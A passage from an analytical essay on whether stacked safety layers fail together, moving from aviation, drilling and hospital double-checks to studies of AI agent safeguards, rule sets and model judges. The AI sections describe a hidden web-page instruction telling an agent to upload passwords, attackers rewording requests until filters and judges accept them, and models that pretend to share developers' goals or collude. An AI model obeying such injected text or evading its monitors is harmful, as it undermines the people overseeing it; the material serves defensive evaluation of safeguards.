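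The blowout preventer's mechanical failure was not behavioral coupling, because the crew's confidence could not stop a steel ram from sealing a pipe. But the crew's poor monitoring made the well harder to seal, because they tried to close the preventer only after oil and gas had already passed above it. Knowing the preventer was there may also have made the earlier decisions feel safer. That would be risk compensation, which is very hard to show from the record of one evening.

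"Entirely inter-dependent" seems too strong a description of the blowout. The pressure test still worked after the cement failed. The bad cement produced an abnormal reading, but people explained it away. The later layers were then weakened by the team's belief that the cement was good, rather than by the failure itself, as in a row of dominoes. If the team had known that the cement had failed, they would surely have watched the well much more closely.

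### Opposite repairs, and hindsight

The two accidents call for nearly opposite fixes. At Überlingen, the pilots and controllers needed more information about what the other safety layers were doing and a clear rule about which layer had priority. BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless it is too dangerous to comply, and that aircraft send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically. On the rig, the later checks should have been more independent of the earlier ones. Somebody could have judged the pressure test without knowing how the cement job had gone, or under instructions to assume that it had failed. ISMP's advice to keep checkers apart would have suited the rig, but separation was part of the problem at Überlingen.

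Although these problems are easier to see in hindsight, people could have noticed many of those at Überlingen before the collision. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had published guidance in 1998 that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, though the guidance had no legal force for either aircraft. Anyone who compared the manuals could have found the contradictions. The Boeing operator's training scenarios, which were typical of the industry, didn't include a conflict between TCAS and a controller. Engineers had also developed a change to the TCAS software before the accident. In a later simulation, this change reversed the original instructions in time to prevent the collision, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed their new instruction.

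The center's weaknesses were also visible before the collision. After two near misses, Swiss investigators and the Swiss regulator had expressed concern about its use of single controllers during the day. Johnson writes that the Swiss organizations missed opportunities to learn from two similar incidents. A memorandum issued six days before the collision listed the systems the maintenance would affect. Nobody could have predicted that the Airbus would be delayed, but a manager could have asked what would happen if a single controller had to handle an unexpected arrival during the maintenance.

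Before the pressure test, it would have helped to ask the crew on the rig what result would convince them that the cement had failed. If they had written down a number, they would have found it harder to explain away a reading of 1,400 pounds per square inch. If they couldn't name any result, their supervisors would have learned before the blowout that the test was no longer working as a separate layer.

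Some findings would count against the coupling explanations. If Tupolev crews often ignored TCAS when no controller had spoken to them, trust in the controller would not explain what happened at Überlingen. If drilling crews misread pressure tests just as often after a cement job they distrusted, confidence in the cement would not explain the misreading at Macondo. A single accident can't supply either comparison, and investigators rarely study operations that end safely. The automatic link that BFU recommended for warning controllers could help with the first comparison if researchers used it to record how often TCAS and controllers give conflicting orders and which order pilots follow, including on flights that land safely.

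## How much protection is lost when layers are coupled?

Accidents like these show that layers can fail together, but not how much protection is lost when they do. The loss depends on how often the second layer misses hazards that the first has missed, and testing each layer separately can't measure that.

### From 1% to 4.6%

For any two layers A and B,

joint miss rate = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

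The share of errors that two layers both miss is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's conditional miss rate, which is the share it misses of the errors that got past the first. This holds whether or not the layers are independent. Two independent nurses who each miss 10% of wrong vials together miss 1%, but if the second misses 46% of the wrong vials that got past the first, together they miss 4.6%.

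We can also write the joint miss rate as the independent product plus a correction:

joint miss rate = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much more often the misses coincide than they would by chance. It is easier to interpret as a correlation, which is 0 when the nurses miss independently and 1 when they miss exactly the same vials. If a and b are the two miss rates, the covariance is the correlation times √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]. If both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.4 gives a covariance of 0.036. Adding this to the product of the miss rates, 0.01, gives a joint miss rate of 4.6%.

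Out of 1,000 wrong vials, 46 now reach patients, instead of the 10 expected if the two nurses' checks were independent. The second nurse is still useful, since 100 would reach patients without her. But a hospital that multiplied the miss rates would underestimate the number of wrong vials reaching patients almost fivefold.

The same correlation causes a larger relative error when the layers are better. If each nurse misses only 1%, assuming independence gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but a correlation of 0.4 makes it about 0.41%, roughly forty times higher. People often multiply miss rates to support claims of very low risk, and a modest correlation undermines those claims most.

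The joint miss rate can't exceed the better layer's own, because a vial that gets past both nurses must have got past the better one. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of safeguards for AI agents, Yang (2026) points out that the correlation between the layers' misses is also limited when their miss rates differ. If one nurse misses 5% and the other 20%, the correlation can't rise above about 0.46. At that point the weaker nurse misses everything the better one misses, so the weaker nurse's check adds nothing even though the correlation looks moderate.

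### When there are too few failures to count

Safety engineers seldom see enough joint failures to estimate a covariance, so they often represent dependence with a single number chosen by judgment. For equipment, the standard choice is the beta factor, which Yang defines as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too.

Suppose a ward has two alarms that each fail 1% of the time, with a beta factor of 10%, meaning that a tenth of each alarm's failures come from a shared cause such as a power cut. Shared causes then silence both alarms 0.1% of the time. Each alarm also fails separately 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide about 0.008% of the time. Both alarms are therefore out about 0.108% of the time, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. A third alarm on the same circuit would barely help, because a power cut would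 silence it too. No number of such alarms would bring the rate below 0.1%, so a backup battery would help more.

The best-known method for human errors is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives the example of an operator who must reopen two neighboring valves after maintenance, where either valve is enough to keep the system working. He forgets a valve of this type once in 100 times. Multiplying these probabilities gives one failure in 10,000, but the true figure is one in 100 if he always forgets both valves together.

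Most pairs of tasks fall in between, so Swain and Guttmann reduced the range to five levels. In the formulas below, k is the second person's ordinary miss rate. The last two columns assume an ordinary miss rate of 10% for both people.

| Level of dependence | Conditional miss rate | If k is 10% | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
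| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that each THERP dependence formula is a weighted average of k, the second person's miss rate without dependence, and certain failure. The weight on certain failure is 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. When both people have the same miss rate, this weight equals the correlation between their misses, so a correlation of 0.4 lies between moderate and high dependence.

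Even low dependence severely limits how much protection a second nurse can add. If training cut her ordinary miss rate from 1% to 0.1%, her miss rate on vials her colleague had already missed would fall only from about 6% to about 5%. The hospital would do better to find out why both nurses miss the same vials.

The weights are guesses. Swain and Guttmann wrote that they "make no apology" for relying on judgment, and told analysts to use real data wherever it existed. According to Yang and Park, the weights have no documented technical basis, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

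Yang and Park tried to replace the guesses with data from student operators who started up a simulated nuclear plant. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the estimated weight ranged from 20% to 100%, but each estimate is based on only one or two trials in which a student failed both actions. The calculation also requires knowing how often students would have missed the second action if it were independent of the first. Yang and Park couldn't get this from the experiment, so they borrowed a figure of 0.1% from another method.

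That figure is probably too low for these students, who failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. If so, the formula counts ordinary difficulty as dependence. In one pair, students who failed the first action also failed the second about 20% of the time, which gave an estimated weight of 20%. If they would have failed the second that often anyway, the true weight was zero.

THERP is also a poor fit for the nurse who relaxes because a colleague will check after her. Swain and Guttmann distinguish direct dependence, where the outcome of one task affects another, from common causes, but they don't try to separate the two in practice. Their formulas start with a failure of the first task and adjust only the probabilities of what happens next, so the first nurse's miss rate enters the calculation as a fixed number. In a newer model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts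 work out in more detail how a first failure changes the context for later actions, but they also work forward from that failure.

### Hard cases

Two nurses who find the same vials difficult can fail together, even if neither influences the other and no single event disables both. Eckhardt and Lee built a model of software failures on this idea. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains the model and extends it to AI systems that write and test code.

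Suppose that 800 of 1,000 wrong vials have clear labels and 200 look like the right drug. Each nurse misses 5% of the clear ones and 30% of the look-alikes, which is 40 plus 60 vials, or 10% overall. On any particular vial, one nurse's miss doesn't change the chance that the other will miss it. Both nurses therefore miss 2 of the clear vials (5% of 5% of 800) and 18 of the look-alikes (30% of 30% of 200). The total is 20 vials, twice the 10 that we would expect from the overall miss rates (10% of 10% of 1,000).

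The first nurse has changed the mix of vials. Look-alikes were a fifth of the vials that reached her but three-fifths of those she missed, so the second nurse's job is harder than her overall miss rate suggests. A third nurse's job would be harder still, because 18 of the 20 remaining vials are look-alikes. She would miss between 5 and 6 of the 20, whereas multiplying three miss rates of 10% predicts that one vial would get past all three nurses.

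In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the covariance between two layers' failures can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Two people with similar training are therefore unlikely to fail independently, even if the hospital keeps them in separate rooms.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to components that work by different methods and so may tend to fail on different cases. Suppose a barcode scanner replaces the second nurse. It misses only 2% of the look-alikes, because it doesn't read the print, but 12% of the clear vials, because their manufacturer uses a foil that crumples. Overall the scanner misses 10%, the same as the nurse did. But only 6 vials now get past both layers, rather than the 10 expected if the layers failed independently.

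Ghanem divides the number of observed joint failures by the number expected if the layers failed independently. The result is 2 for the two nurses and 0.6 for the nurse and the scanner, although all three layers have the same overall miss rate. A hospital that compared the scanner and the second nurse only on individual accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

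In 2011, Nancy Leveson criticized the Swiss cheese model for assuming that layers are independent. She had helped test that assumption in software 25 years earlier. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority's answer. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and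 compared the answers with those of a 28th program that others had already tested on millions of cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

Some pairs did much worse than this average suggests. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times, including all the cases that version 8 failed. A system that failed only when both did would have failed as often as version 8 alone, although multiplying their failure rates predicts less than one joint failure in a million cases. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59, the highest these two failure rates allow. Other pairs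 were close to independent. Versions 6 and 22, also from different universities, failed together 15 times, where independence would predict about 11.

These counts somewhat overstate the danger. Each program produced 241 results for every case, and Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of them was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same case in different ways, and comparing their answers might have exposed the problem.

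The mistakes fit the idea that some cases are hard for everyone. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. More than one tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, which would leave the faults in finished programs more alike than the ones people originally made.

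The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other software. They concluded only that the method may be less reliable than theory predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Ghanem reports that researchers repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in two 2026 preprints and also found many shared failures.

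Hardware layers may come closer to independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that parts that wear out physically can fail independently, but that the same isn't obviously true of design faults in software. A misleading label is more like a design fault, because it is there from the start for every nurse who reads it.

### When the second layer makes things worse

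In the cases so far, adding a second layer has done no harm, because the same hazards arrived and the first layer worked as it did before. Under those conditions, correlation can at most erase the second layer's benefit, as when version 20 added nothing to version 8.

Behavioral coupling can, because it changes the first layer. Suppose A's miss rate was a₀ before the hospital added B and is a₁ afterwards, and that B misses a share c of what A now misses. The joint miss rate is a₁ × c, so adding B makes things worse only if

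a₁ × c > a₀

For example, a nurse misses 5% of wrong vials when she works alone, but 15% when she knows that a colleague will check after her. The colleague misses 40% of those, so together they miss 6% (15% × 40%), which is more than the nurse missed alone. Since her miss rate tripled, the colleague would have to catch more than two-thirds of the wrong vials she misses for the second check to make patients safer.

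In this example, the harm requires both coupling and dependence. Suppose the second nurse's ordinary miss rate is 10%. If the first nurse relaxed but the two nurses' misses stayed independent, the joint miss rate would be 1.5%. If the first nurse didn't relax but the second still missed 40% of what she let through, it would be 2%. Either would be a clear improvement on 5%, so a hospital that looked for only one of these problems could reasonably conclude that it was too small to matter.

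Testing the nurses after the change wouldn't necessarily reveal the harm either. The hospital would find that the first nurse misses 15%, the second 10%, and the two together 6%, so the pair would seem safer than either nurse alone. The hospital would have to compare that 6% with the original 5% to see that the second check had made patients less safe.

B's conditional miss rate may also change when A relaxes. The extra vials that a less careful nurse misses are probably ones she used to catch, so they may be fairly easy for a colleague to catch. Suppose that out of every 1,000 wrong vials, she used to miss 50 look-alikes and now misses the same 50 plus 100 with clear labels. If her colleague catches 15 of the look-alikes and misses 5 of the clearly labeled vials, 40 vials reach patients, down from 50 before the second check was added. The second check does harm only if the newly missed vials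 that get past it outnumber the old ones it catches. A hospital that tested the colleague only on look-alikes would find that she misses 70% and wrongly predict that 105 of the 150 vials would get through.

The experiments on shared monitoring suggest that this condition is hard to meet but not impossible. In the simulated chemical plant, people left 22% of the machine's diagnoses unchecked when working alone and 41% when working with a partner. For the pair to do worse than one person alone, the partner would have had to skip more than about 54% of the diagnoses the first person left unchecked, but the partner skipped only about a third of them. The less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial may have met the condition, since their double checks caught slightly fewer errors than their single checks, but that difference could have been due to chance.

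### More hazards

The condition above assumes that the number of hazards stays the same. If it doesn't, the hospital has to calculate

expected harm = number of hazards × joint miss rate × average harm per missed hazard

Suppose 1,000 wrong vials enter a ward each year and a nurse working alone misses 5% of them, so 50 reach patients. Adding a second check lowers the joint miss rate to 2%, which would let only 20 through. But the managers now feel safe enough to buy cheaper drugs in look-alike vials, so 3,000 wrong vials arrive and 60 reach patients. More patients get the wrong drug even though the checks catch a larger share of the wrong vials than before. In general, more hazards get through whenever their number grows by a larger factor than the joint miss rate falls, which in this example is a factor of 2.5.

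Whether this result is bad depends on why the number of hazards rose. If the hospital had three times as many wrong vials because it treated three times as many patients, each patient's risk has fallen by 60%, even though total harm has risen by a fifth. Most people would probably accept this, but object if the hospital treated the same number of patients and had more wrong vials only because it was saving money. The hospital should report both the total harm and the harm per patient.

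A safeguard can also add hazards of its own, like the drips in the hot cheese model. Knight and Leveson mention in a footnote that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can fail. Such failures add to the number of hazards, so a calculation based only on how well the layers catch existing hazards will omit them.

### Why accident records are not enough

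Each part of these calculations needs different data.

| Quantity | What the hospital has to count |
|---|---|
| A's miss rate without B | Hazards that A misses when A knows nobody will check afterwards |
| A's miss rate with B | Hazards of the same kind that A misses when A knows B will check |
| B's conditional miss rate | How many of A's misses B catches and how many B lets through |
| Correlation | What both layers do with every hazard, including those A catches |
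| Effect of difficulty | Both layers' misses for each kind of hazard |
| Exposure | Hazards that arrive before and after the hospital adds B |

An accident record contains only the hazards that got past every layer and did noticeable harm. Ten such accidents could result from 1,000 wrong vials reaching two independent nurses who each miss 10%, or from about 217 wrong vials reaching two nurses with the same miss rates whose misses have a correlation of 0.4. These cases can't be distinguished from the record alone, because it doesn't include the total number of wrong vials.

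Reports of near misses help a little. Every wrong vial that the second nurse catches got past the first, so the hospital can estimate the second nurse's conditional miss rate if it also learns of every wrong vial that got past both. But it won't hear about errors that do no visible harm. It also can't calculate the correlation, because vials that the first nurse catches never reach the second. Knight and Leveson avoided these problems by running every program on every case and checking the results against a trusted set of answers. Swain and Guttmann observed that analysts may find data on how accurately one person does a task but none on how accurately another person checks it.

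Swain and Guttmann also note that people often take extra precautions for a while after finding an error. If the hospital uses records from shortly after an accident, its nurses may therefore appear more careful than they usually are.

A hospital could get most of the missing numbers by planting harmless wrong vials. If it plants 200 and each nurse misses 10%, two independent nurses should let about 2 through, and two nurses whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 should let about 9 through. That difference is usually large enough to detect. If each nurse misses only 1%, even the correlated pair would let through fewer than one of the 200 on average, so the hospital would need to plant thousands.

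Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical number of experiments could justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates such software needs. They also consider the other arguments for independence too weak.

Planted vials also have a weakness, because nurses who suspect a test may check more carefully than usual. The hospital has to measure how well the first nurse works alone before it adds the second check, since afterwards it can do so only by removing that check.

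## Do the safety layers around AI systems miss the same cases?

Cases that several safety layers all miss should be easier to count in AI systems than on hospital wards, because researchers can run every layer on every test case, as Knight and Leveson did with their 27 programs. Few researchers have done this. The results so far suggest that layers built from similar language models often miss the same cases, while layers that use different methods share fewer misses.

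Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use other software, look after its servers. The agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to upload the company's passwords. Several layers could prevent this:

- Safety training makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests.
- An input filter may spot the hidden instruction before the model reads it, and an output filter may catch the passwords on their way out.
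- Action rules compare each command with known dangerous patterns before the agent can run it.
- A model judge, which is another language model, reads the command and decides whether to allow it.
- Isolation limits what the agent can reach, so the passwords may not be on its machine at all.
- Monitoring looks for trouble in the record of what the agent has done.
- A human reviewer approves or rejects the riskiest steps.

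A filter or judge that researchers test separately on a fixed set of cases can't become less strict because another layer is present. If two layers tested this way miss the same cases more often than chance predicts, the misses have a shared cause.

### One rule layer and four judges

Yang tested five layers on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which were dangerous enough that a layer should block them. One layer was a set of 174 rules that each searched the action's text for a pattern. The other four were models that judged each action: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

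Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of the dangerous actions would have been missed by both, but 5.2% were, so Opus caught only half of what Haiku missed. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent of Opus's, about 1.4% would have been missed by both, close to the actual 1.3%. The rules caught 88% of what Opus missed, about the same share as they caught of all dangerous actions.

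| Pair | Joint misses expected if independent (of 560) | Joint misses observed | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 6 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10 | 43 | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10 | 49 | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 8 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 8 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13 | 10 | 2.13 |

The last column is Yang's own measure. It asks how many independent layers would let through as little as the real stack does, if each of them had the stack's typical miss rate:

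multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Two nurses who each miss 10% of wrong vials count as 2 layers if 1% of wrong vials get past both, and as 1 layer if 10% do. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% get past both, and the nurses count as 1.34 layers. Haiku and Opus together count as almost exactly the same number of layers, so a company that adds one to the other gets about a third of the extra layer it might expect.

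When two layers have unequal miss rates, their score can be well above 1 even if the second layer adds nothing. Suppose one nurse misses 5% of wrong vials, and a second misses 20% and catches none that the first missed. Together they miss 5%, which counts as 1.3 layers because their typical miss rate is 10%. Beside each result, Yang reports this minimum, the score the pair would get if the weaker layer added nothing. It is between 1.00 and 1.12 for the pairs in the table, so unequal miss rates don't explain the rules' scores near 2.

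The measure also leaves out how many dangerous actions each layer misses. Two independent layers that each miss half of dangerous actions count as 2 layers but let a quarter of those actions through. This matters for the rules, which missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the study's three test sets but 53% in the third. That set covered areas the rules hadn't been written for, such as cloud accounts and databases.

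### A better rule set that added nothing

Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations to a human as misses. But of the dangerous actions that three judges missed, the expanded rules caught exactly the same ones as the old rules, whichever three of the four judges were used. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates would have predicted that a fifth fewer dangerous actions would get past both.

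The reason is that the new rules caught actions the judges were already catching. In the cloud test set, where nearly all the improvement occurred, each of the four judges had caught every newly blocked action. Similarly, a hospital could improve its barcode scanner on vials with large, clear labels. The scanner would do better in tests, but just as many patients would get the wrong drug, because the nurses never misread those labels.

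Removing the easy misses also left the rules more correlated with the judges, because the judges missed a larger share of the cases the rules still missed. So a layer can become more accurate and less independent at the same time, with no change in what gets through both layers.

A weak layer can also catch actions that other layers miss. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when Yang tested it alone, yet it caught a few that three judges had all missed. These numbers are small, and the result for the cloud rules rests on fewer than twenty newly caught actions. Other improvements to the rules might well catch actions that the judges miss. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a developer can't tell from a layer's own accuracy what it will add to a stack.

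### Who handles the escalations?

The judges could also answer "review", which passes the decision to a human. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other layers. Its miss rate on dangerous actions was 1.4% if we assume a competent person handles those cases, and 9.8% if we assume nobody does.

Whether escalations count as catches also affects which combination of layers misses fewer dangerous actions. When they counted as catches, the four judges together missed 5 and the rules with Opus missed 7. When they counted as misses, the four judges missed 19, while the rules with Opus still missed 7. A company choosing between three more judges and one set of rules would therefore get opposite answers depending on whether anyone reads the escalations. Yang found five conclusions that changed with the scoring. The study had no human reviewers, so it could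 not settle which scoring was right.

The split between rules and judges appears under both ways of scoring, but the evidence that the judges are correlated with one another is much stronger than the evidence that the rules are independent of them. Every pair of judges showed a statistically significant correlation, whereas the rules and Opus had only seven joint misses, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Yang tested whether the rules were close enough to independent, using limits fixed before collecting the final judges' answers, and could not establish that they were.

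Combining the three test sets also makes the rules look slightly more independent of the judges. The typical correlation between the rules and a judge was about zero in the combined data, but about 0.09 and 0.10 in two of the three sets separately. Neither figure is reliably different from zero, but the combined result is still not the best estimate for any particular kind of action.

The result was also weaker on 558 risky pieces of code that another team had collected. Every layer missed most of them, and the misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Pairs of judges still overlapped more. This test is important because Yang also developed the rule system, and the three main test sets come from the same project. The study is a preprint by one author, and someone else should repeat it with different rules and actions.

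### Why judges miss the same actions

Two judges may miss the same dangerous action because it is hard for any judge to recognize, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because their training left them with the same weaknesses. If a developer adds a second judge with different training, it might catch actions the first missed because of its training, but it won't help much with those that are hard for any judge to recognize.

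Yang tried to separate these explanations by scoring each action's difficulty according to how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the difficulty score and how escalations were counted. The rest doesn't necessarily come from shared blind spots, because a better measure of difficulty might explain more of it. Disguised commands don't seem to be the explanation, since pairs of judges were, if anything, less likely to miss those together.

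Combining judges from different companies didn't help much here. When escalations are counted as misses, pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the other four judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models.

Two larger studies suggest this is a general problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

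The 60% is calculated only from questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't show how often both were wrong, so it isn't a conditional miss rate and doesn't belong in the formula for joint misses. A judge that only allows or blocks actions can miss a dangerous one only by allowing it, so the more relevant question is whether two judges miss the same actions.

Agreement on wrong answers matters more directly when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, because a judge that shares a model's wrong answer will mark it correct.

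*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as judges of answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Two models counted as similar if their answers agreed more than their accuracy would predict. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a version of the test with known answers.

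Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. If it continues, then by the time humans can no longer check the work and developers rely most on model judges, those judges may share more of the errors they are supposed to catch.

That is a reasonable worry, but both studies used models available by early 2025 and relied mainly on multiple-choice tests. Goel and colleagues also point out that they found only a correlation between similarity and judges' scores. Showing causation would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

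Yang's judges are newer models and assessed actions instead of exam answers, but their misses were still correlated. The pattern is therefore less likely to be limited to older models or to exams.

Ghanem suggests that a different company's model may be a poor second opinion because two models can share public training data, an ancestor model, a method of safety training, or the instructions and software around them. Changing the supplier may leave most of these the same. Under a standard for software checking, two organizations can even count as independent while licensing the same model. Ghanem argues that AI systems that write software, defend it and test it for weaknesses will therefore tend to fail together, but calls this a hypothesis. Existing studies cover pairs of programs or models judging models, and nobody has measured all three roles together.

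### When an attacker chooses the cases

The dangerous actions in Yang's test were written in advance, and nobody revised them to get past the layers. A real attacker who knows the rules can write a command that none of them matches, then reword it until the judge accepts it too. The joint miss rate of 1.3% on a fixed list is therefore a poor guide to how often such an attacker would succeed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did let the attacker adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training, and used a search program to reword 100 harmful requests until the model complied. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. Six of the safeguards barely helped, leaving the rate at 65% to 75%. The seventh, a language model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers, cut the rate to 3%.

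The failures of the six weak safeguards had an average correlation of about 0.59, partly because the model complies with some harmful requests more readily than others, with or without safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, so the 0.59 is not by itself strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. Adjusting for these differences between requests removed 71% of the association between the weak safeguards, but only 34% on a second model that refused more often.

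Yang notes that the judges' correlations resemble those in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. Alotaibi and Ahmed now say that version wrongly described safeguards as failing on the same inputs, when the attacker had written a new prompt for each safeguard. The two sets of correlations therefore measure different things, even if they are similar in size.

To predict how safeguards will perform together, a tester might attack each one separately and count the requests that beat all of them. For the six weak safeguards, 47% of requests did. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six as a single stack, 57% of attempts succeeded. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so the stack improved on it by 8 percentage points, less than half of the predicted 18.

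Luck in the separate attacks may explain part of the gap between predicted and actual success rates. If two runs against the model with no safeguards each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%. A tester who mistook these for tests of two different safeguards would wrongly conclude that the pair blocked some attacks. The results were similar for three of the four real pairs tested. The separate attacks predicted success rates of 65% to 67%, but the attack on the actual pair succeeded 72% to 76% of the time.

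Even the strong safeguard did worse against a different attacker. When another language model rewrote the requests, 19% of the attacks got past it, up from 3% for the first attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort. Adding the six weak safeguards to the strong one made no detectable difference to the first attack's success rate, but it raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

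These figures come from small, old models, and the figures for a current system would be different. But testing safeguards separately has the same problem whatever the model's age. If an attack sometimes fails by luck, requiring it to succeed in several separate tests will make any stack of safeguards look safer than it is.

### Comparing techniques by how they could fail

Some failures are hard to test because the conditions for them haven't arisen yet or because nobody has built the safety layer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, instead reason about what each technique depends on. They note that ten techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing, would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

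They then compare seven ways of training or designing a safe AI system with seven conditions under which such a technique might fail:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
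- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- A model behaves well in training but generalizes dangerously to new situations.

The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice share most of their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they prefer. In the second, another AI system does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge the second and third vulnerable to the same six conditions, which are all the ones they consider except cost. They judge the first vulnerable to five of those six. The sixth, collusion, doesn't apply because no second AI system is involved.

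A combination of debate and representation engineering is more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to encourage or suppress traits such as honesty, and it avoids several of debate's weaknesses. In the comparison, the only weakness that both clearly share is dangerous generalization. This limited overlap justifies research on the pair but not yet reliance on it, because nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system or that the two methods can be combined.

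Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries could easily change. In one technique, a human breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system is then trained on the result. Dung and Mai list this technique in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Such a table also doesn't show how strongly failures are correlated. A shared weakness means that each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under the same condition, but the table doesn't show how likely that condition is or how often both techniques would fail if it arose. Two nurses are both vulnerable to fatigue, but if they work different shifts, they may seldom be tired on the same day. Yang could not have learned from any count of shared weaknesses that two judges would jointly miss 5.2% of dangerous actions,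 or that the new cloud rules would catch nothing the judges had missed.

A measured correlation applies only to the kinds of cases tested. If no model in the test pretends to be aligned, the results can't show which layers would fail against one that does. A correlation also doesn't identify its cause, so Yang can't say how much of the judges' overlap comes from hard cases. Reasoning about what two layers depend on can suggest a cause and sometimes a fix.

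It can also reveal a common weakness in layers that look independent in the data. The rules and the judges in Yang's study receive only the text of a proposed action. A command to delete a database may be routine on a test copy and disastrous on the real one, and if the text doesn't show which database is the target, both layers may let the command through. Isolation could still prevent the damage if the agent had no access to the real database. None of these researchers measured isolation, monitoring or human review, so a developer would have to build such cases and run the whole stack on them to learn whether those layers fail separately.

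## Do AI safety layers change how other layers perform?

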